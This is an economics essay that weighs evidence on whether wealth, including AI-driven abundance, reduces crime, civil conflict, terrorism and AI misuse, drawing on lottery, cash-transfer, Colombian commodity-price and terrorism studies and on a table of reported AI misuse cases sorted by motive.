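In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head.

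For the United States, that would be roughly $300 billion a year. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* puts worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million, about 3,000 times less. Rich societies evidently buy less safety than is optimal in these models. But direct spending understates what they give up, because it leaves out the consumption people forgo when rules hold back risky technology, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out about existential risk in general. For example, Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would not appear in a count of research budgets.

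## What wealth has done to crime, war, terrorism and AI misuse

American men in the lowest tenth by income are 60 times as likely as those in the highest tenth to receive a prison sentence within five years, according to *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025). Even in Sweden, which has low inequality and a generous welfare state, the ratio is 20. These gaps don't by themselves show that abundance would reduce crime, because a criminal record also makes it harder to earn money, and an addiction can cause both poverty and crime. To measure the effect of money itself, researchers need to study people who became richer for reasons unrelated to their character.

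### Money without a better job

Lotteries come close to providing such people. In the first version of their study, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2023) matched players in four Swedish lotteries to the national register of convictions. They compared players who had the same chance of winning each prize, for example because they held the same number of tickets in the same draw, so only luck decided who became rich. The 2025 version adds nearly 1.2 million American winners. The American records don't show how many tickets people bought, so Cesarini and colleagues compared winners of large and small prizes, then subtracted the difference between people who would later win large prizes and people who would later win small ones.

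The table shows how winning $100,000 after tax changed people's chances of being convicted, or in the United States of going to prison, over the next seven years. The intervals were calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Average rate | Effect of $100,000, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden: any conviction | 3.77% | +0.19 | −0.11 to +0.48 |
| Sweden: crime for economic gain | 0.95% | +0.03 | −0.13 to +0.18 |
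| Sweden: violent crime | 0.64% | +0.02 | −0.13 to +0.17 |
| Sweden: drug crime | 0.32% | −0.04 | −0.10 to +0.01 |
| Sweden: traffic crime | 2.24% | −0.01 | −0.23 to +0.21 |
| United States: prison | 1.15% | +0.04 | −0.07 to +0.16 |

None of these effects is distinguishable from zero. For all Swedish crime together, the interval excludes a fall of more than about 3 per cent. But traffic offences are by far the most common crime in the data, so this is weaker evidence about theft and fraud. For crimes committed for economic gain, the interval allows a fall of 13 per cent.

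Money didn't clearly reduce crime among the people most likely to offend either. Among Swedes with a previous conviction, the estimated fall was 0.27 percentage points from an average of 13.2 per cent, but the interval runs from a fall of 1.35 points to a rise of 0.82. In the poorest tenth of Swedish households, winners of larger prizes were more likely to commit crimes, though this may be due to chance because the researchers examined many subgroups.

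A lottery prize gives the winner more to lose by going to prison, but it doesn't change *w*, the hourly wage for lawful work in Becker's model. The study therefore tests whether need drives people to crime and whether having more to lose restrains them. It doesn't test the opportunity cost effect. Becker's model doesn't clearly predict the result, because wealth can also make people more willing to take risks.

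Several earlier studies did find that cash reduced crime, but the cash often came with conditions. Some former prisoners, for example, would have lost their payments by returning to crime. Cesarini and colleagues think incentives like these may explain why the earlier results differ from theirs. If so, payments that people can lose prevent more crime than unconditional ones.

Alaska provides a test with smaller sums. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from an investment fund started with oil revenue. In *Universal Cash and Crime*, Watson, Guettabi and Reimer (2020) used the timing of the payment to estimate the dividend's effect on crime. They used daily police reports from Anchorage, the state's largest city, for 2000 to 2016, when the average dividend was $1,600. Drug and alcohol incidents rose by 14 per cent the day after the payment and stayed about 10 per cent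 above normal for four weeks. Property crime fell by 8 per cent over those weeks, and violent crime didn't change.

The Institute of Social and Economic Research's *PFD study shows little impact on crime* (2019) estimates that dividend payments increase a year's substance-abuse incidents by 1.05 per cent and reduce its property crime by 0.61 per cent. An 8 per cent fall in property crime that lasts four weeks is about 0.6 per cent of the year's total, so the yearly figure is essentially the short effect averaged over the year. That figure doesn't show how much crime Alaska would have without the dividend.

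The Alaskan result suggests that some people steal because they are short of cash that month, and abundance could prevent those thefts. But larger dividends didn't reduce property crime further, and they came with more substance abuse. Greater wealth may therefore increase some offences that cost money to commit.

### Cash with and without therapy

Most lottery players aren't career criminals, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to people who already live by crime. *Reducing Crime and Violence* (Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan, 2017) studied such men in Liberia, randomly assigning them to eight weeks of group therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. The therapy taught self-control and encouraged the men to stop seeing themselves as criminals. Cash alone and therapy alone each reduced crime and violence at first, but the effects faded. Men who received the cash after the therapy committed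 much less crime for at least a year.

The researchers followed up the 999 men ten years later. Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*, report that therapy alone reduced antisocial behaviour, such as robbery and selling drugs, by 0.2 standard deviations, and therapy with cash reduced it by 0.25. If the men's scores follow a bell curve, a reduction of 0.25 means that the average man who received both behaved better than about 60 per cent of those who received neither. The men who had been at highest risk improved most. Cash alone had no effect after ten years, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Long-Term Impact of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy and Cash Transfers* (2023).

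Many of the men used the grants to start small businesses, but most of those businesses failed within a year, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy as a Cost-Effective Tool for Sustained Violence Reduction* (2022), and the cash didn't improve the men's economic position after one year or after ten. A grant may therefore not give a poor man a better living, and the experiment couldn't test the opportunity cost effect, which would require seeing whether a lasting better living kept the men out of crime. It does show that habits and self-image can matter when income doesn't change. The researchers think the cash helped mainly by giving the men more time to practise what they had learned in therapy.

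### Coffee and oil in Colombia

A better test of the opportunity cost effect needs a lasting change in what work pays. Colombia had such a change during its civil war, in which left-wing guerrillas fought the government and right-wing paramilitaries that landowners and drug traffickers had helped create. Both guerrillas and paramilitaries recruited rural workers. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, examined how the violence changed when the prices of Colombia's exports changed.

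They used records of attacks, clashes and casualties in 978 Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005. When the price of coffee fell, they compared the change in violence in places that grew a lot of coffee with that in places that grew little or none. They did the same for oil. Violence in Colombia might have affected the coffee price, so they relied on price movements that followed changes in exports from Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia.

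The price paid to Colombian coffee growers roughly halved between 1997 and 2003, and the price of oil nearly quadrupled between 1998 and 2005. Dube and Vargas give these changes as 68 and 137 per cent because they measure them in logarithms. The table shows the yearly increase in violence that they attribute to each price change, for the average municipality producing the commodity compared with municipalities that produced none. The 95 per cent intervals and the three smallest oil figures are derived from their published estimates.

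| Measure of violence | After the fall in coffee prices | After the rise in oil prices |
|---|---|---|
| Guerrilla attacks | +18% (4 to 33) | +2% (−6 to 10) |
| Paramilitary attacks | +31% (8 to 54) | +14% (8 to 19) |
| Clashes | +22% (7 to 37) | +1% (−3 to 5) |
| Casualties | +14% (−1 to 29) | +1% (−2 to 4) |

Violence rose in coffee areas as they became poorer and in oil areas as they became richer, though only paramilitary attacks clearly increased in the oil areas.

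The difference lies in who receives the income. Growing coffee takes many workers, so when its price falls, people can earn less lawfully and give up less by joining an armed group. In the average coffee municipality, each 1 per cent fall in the price reduced wages by 0.56 per cent and working hours by 0.43 per cent, compared with places that grew none. Pumping oil takes few workers, so wages hardly changed when its price rose, but local governments collected more in royalties, and armed groups kidnapped more politicians and community leaders. An earlier draft by Dube and Vargas (2009) describes how paramilitaries drilled into pipelines to steal oil, and how the mayors of six oil towns gave one group control of more than half their budgets.

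Coffee shows the opportunity cost effect, and oil shows the prize effect, which Dube and Vargas call "rapacity". Other exports followed the same pattern. Higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco, which need many workers, went with less violence, while higher prices for coal and gold went with more. Satellite images showed no extra coca planting in coffee areas, which is evidence against the rival explanation that ruined coffee farmers turned to growing coca, the raw material for cocaine, and that the drug trade brought the violence.

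All this happened in a country already at war, where armed groups were ready to hire. This is good evidence that wages affect how intensely such groups fight, but weaker evidence about whether a peaceful country would go to war. The evidence also concerns fighters who needed a living, not the presidents and generals who start wars between states.

### Whether AI wealth is more like coffee or oil

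If AI raises people's pay, the wealth it creates should work like a rise in the coffee price. If most of the wealth goes to the owners of AI companies, chips and data centres, it should work more like a rise in the oil price. *Labour's share* of output, the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits, helps to distinguish the two cases.

Labour's share of output in American businesses outside farming fell to a record low of 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, The Tribune reports. After inflation, hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent over the year, about half as fast as output per hour, so workers were still getting richer but more slowly than the businesses they worked for.

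Suppose the economy produces 100, of which workers receive 53 and everyone else 47. AI then doubles output to 200, while labour's share falls to 40 per cent. Workers now receive 80, about 50 per cent more than before, and everyone else's income rises from 47 to 120. If all the income that doesn't go to workers could be seized, the contest model of guns and butter would predict about 69 per cent more fighting, because the prize has grown faster than wages. If labour's share had stayed at 53 per cent, the model would predict no change in fighting.

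However, AI profits are harder to seize than oil. An armed gang can drill into a pipeline, but it can't run a chip factory or force a stock exchange to recognise it as a company's owner. More likely targets are bank balances and secrets that hackers can reach. Another is control of the government, which can tax or confiscate AI profits, much as Colombian towns collected royalties. AI wealth might therefore encourage hacking and struggles for political power much more than rural warfare.

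Today's economy is still far from the oil case, since workers receive more than half of output. AI may not be responsible for the recent fall in labour's share, which began before companies started using language models. But if AI systems replace workers faster than they create new jobs, AI wealth will become more like oil wealth.

Some countries could experience both kinds of shock at once. Many people in India and the Philippines work in call centres that serve foreign companies. If AI does the same work for less, the price of their labour will fall, as the price of coffee did, while profits grow elsewhere. Cheap AI services would also benefit these countries, but workers who lose their jobs may not gain as much from cheaper software as they lose in pay.

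### Income and terrorism

One test of whether poverty causes terrorism is whether terrorists are unusually poor. *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003), by the economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková, compared 129 members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah who had died in action with other Lebanese people of similar age. About 28 per cent of the fighters came from poor families, compared with 33 per cent of the population, and 47 per cent had at least a secondary education, compared with 38 per cent. These figures give no sign that the fighters were unusually poor, though with so few fighters the difference in poverty could easily be chance.

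Krueger and Malečková also used a December 2001 poll of Palestinians, in which better-educated people were no less likely to support attacks on Israelis. Once they accounted for civil liberties, they found that poorer countries didn't produce more international terrorists.

These comparisons test whether people with poor prospects are more likely to become terrorists, but prospects are not randomly assigned. Terrorist groups can also choose among volunteers. If a recession brings a group a hundred applicants, it may pick the ten most educated. Its fighters would then be well educated even though hardship had increased the number of applicants.

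Walter Enders, Gary Hoover and Todd Sandler found in *The Changing Nonlinear Relationship between Income and Terrorism* (2016) that terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2010 were most common in middle-income countries, and less common in both the poorest and the richest. From the early 1990s, as religious and nationalist groups became more important than left-wing ones, the peak moved towards poorer countries. This pattern suggests that a poor country might have more terrorism as its economy starts to grow and less once it is rich. But rich countries also tend to have better police and more stable governments, so their income may not be what protects them. The movement of the peak suggests that the ideologies of the time matter as well as income.

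Neither paper says much about the attacks that would kill the most people, because such attacks are so rare. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and its members included a trained chemist and a heart surgeon. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands. Members with such skills could have had comfortable careers, so it is hard to see what higher wages would have offered them. The cult used its money to build a factory where it hoped to make sarin by the tonne.

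Aum's biological weapons failed. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but the strain was one used in animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have died. The cult had ample money and several educated scientists but lacked some of the expertise it needed. Wealth did more to equip a group like this than to weaken its motives, and AI might supply some of the missing expertise.

### Why people have misused AI

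Governments, AI developers and security companies have described many cases of AI misuse since the start of 2025. The table sorts some of the clearest cases by apparent motive.

| Main motive | Case | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Theft of data from at least 17 organisations with Claude Code, followed by ransom demands, 2025 | Anthropic |
| Money | Theft of 8.2 million records, followed by ransom demands, 2026 | South Korean police |
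| Money | Unauthorised payments from financial companies, 2026 | Indian authorities |
| Money for a state | North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false identities, 2025 | Anthropic |
| State purposes | Spying on about 30 targets with Claude Code, 2025 | Anthropic |
| State purposes | Vapor Panda's attacks with ARTEX, 2026 | CrowdStrike |
| Ideology | Bombing of a fertility clinic in California, May 2025 | US federal prosecutors |
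| Not established | Break-ins at more than 100 companies with Cairn, 2026 | NorForge and Reuters |
| Not established | Break-in at an unclassified CIA system, 2026 | American officials |

Most of the cases with a known motive involve money or a state. OpenAI's June 2025 threat report shows a similar pattern. It describes ten operations, most of them propaganda, spying or fraud, and says that four probably came from China. The California bombing is a rare case of AI use in ideological violence. The bomber opposed human reproduction, and prosecutors say he used an AI chat program to research explosives. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. It isn't clear how much the program added to what he could have found with a search engine.

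The table is a poor guide to how common each motive is. Anthropic and OpenAI choose which cases to publish, and they can only watch people who use their own systems, not someone running an open-weight model at home. Security companies study the attackers who threaten their customers, so they are likely to notice spies and thieves before they notice a lone extremist. Investigators may not learn that an extremist used AI until they search his devices after an attack. Everyday fraud may be missing because there is too much of it for each case to deserve a report. Some misuse also fits none of the four motives, such as making fake sexual images of a classmate out of spite.

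The individual cases show how abundance might affect each motive. Better pay might keep people like the alleged leader in the Korean case, a former penetration tester, in honest work, although he had apparently already left it. But higher pay could make the North Korean scheme more attractive, because its workers steal wages. If a remote programming job pays twice as much, each false identity earns the regime twice as much.

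There is little reason to expect abundance to reduce spying with AI. Spies want information about their rivals, and a richer rival has more technology to copy. The bargaining model suggests that prosperity gives states more to lose from open war, but spying with AI is cheap and has rarely led to severe punishment. Higher incomes are also least likely to change motives like those of the clinic bomber, who was willing to die for a cause that wasn't economic.

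### From modest gains to abundance

A $100,000 prize is a large sum for one family but tiny compared with some forecasts of AI wealth. The Swedish figures rule out a fall in the conviction rate of more than about 0.11 percentage points per $100,000. If the effect grew in proportion to the prize, $1 million could still cut the rate by more than a quarter, from 3.8 to about 2.7 per cent. Winners of large prizes showed no sign of such a fall, but there were few of them.

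Lottery winners also become richer relative to their neighbours, whereas general abundance would make people richer only in absolute terms. If people commit crimes partly because they resent having less than others, winning the lottery should have reduced crime more than abundance would, but it didn't noticeably reduce crime.

Abundance could, however, change things that a single lottery prize can't. A whole neighbourhood might get better schools, treatment for addiction and less lead in its water, and a teenager's friends would have good prospects too. The lottery studies partly test this, because they follow the winners' children. In Sweden, an extra $100,000 for the parents had no clear effect on whether a child had a conviction by the age of 25. But the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 0.92 percentage points from an average of 10.8 per cent, and the children mostly still had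 the same classmates.

None of these studies can detect a change in the number of people willing to commit mass murder. If one person in a million is willing, as Bostrom suggests, the Swedish study's 280,000 people and the 1.2 million American winners would together include one or two such people. Wealth could have changed their minds or made them more dangerous without measurably affecting the results. The few known cases are better evidence about this group than the averages are, and Aum Shinrikyo is a discouraging case.

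The evidence suggests that abundance is most likely to reduce crime and violence among people who fight or steal because they have no better way to earn a living, if it reaches them as steady pay or as payments they would lose by offending. Cash alone is less promising, especially for men whose habits and friends already tie them to crime. The Colombian results suggest that higher wages would do the most good in poor countries where armed groups are recruiting. Judging by the growth figures for sub-Saharan Africa, many of those countries would be among the last to become rich, and some could lose jobs to AI before then.
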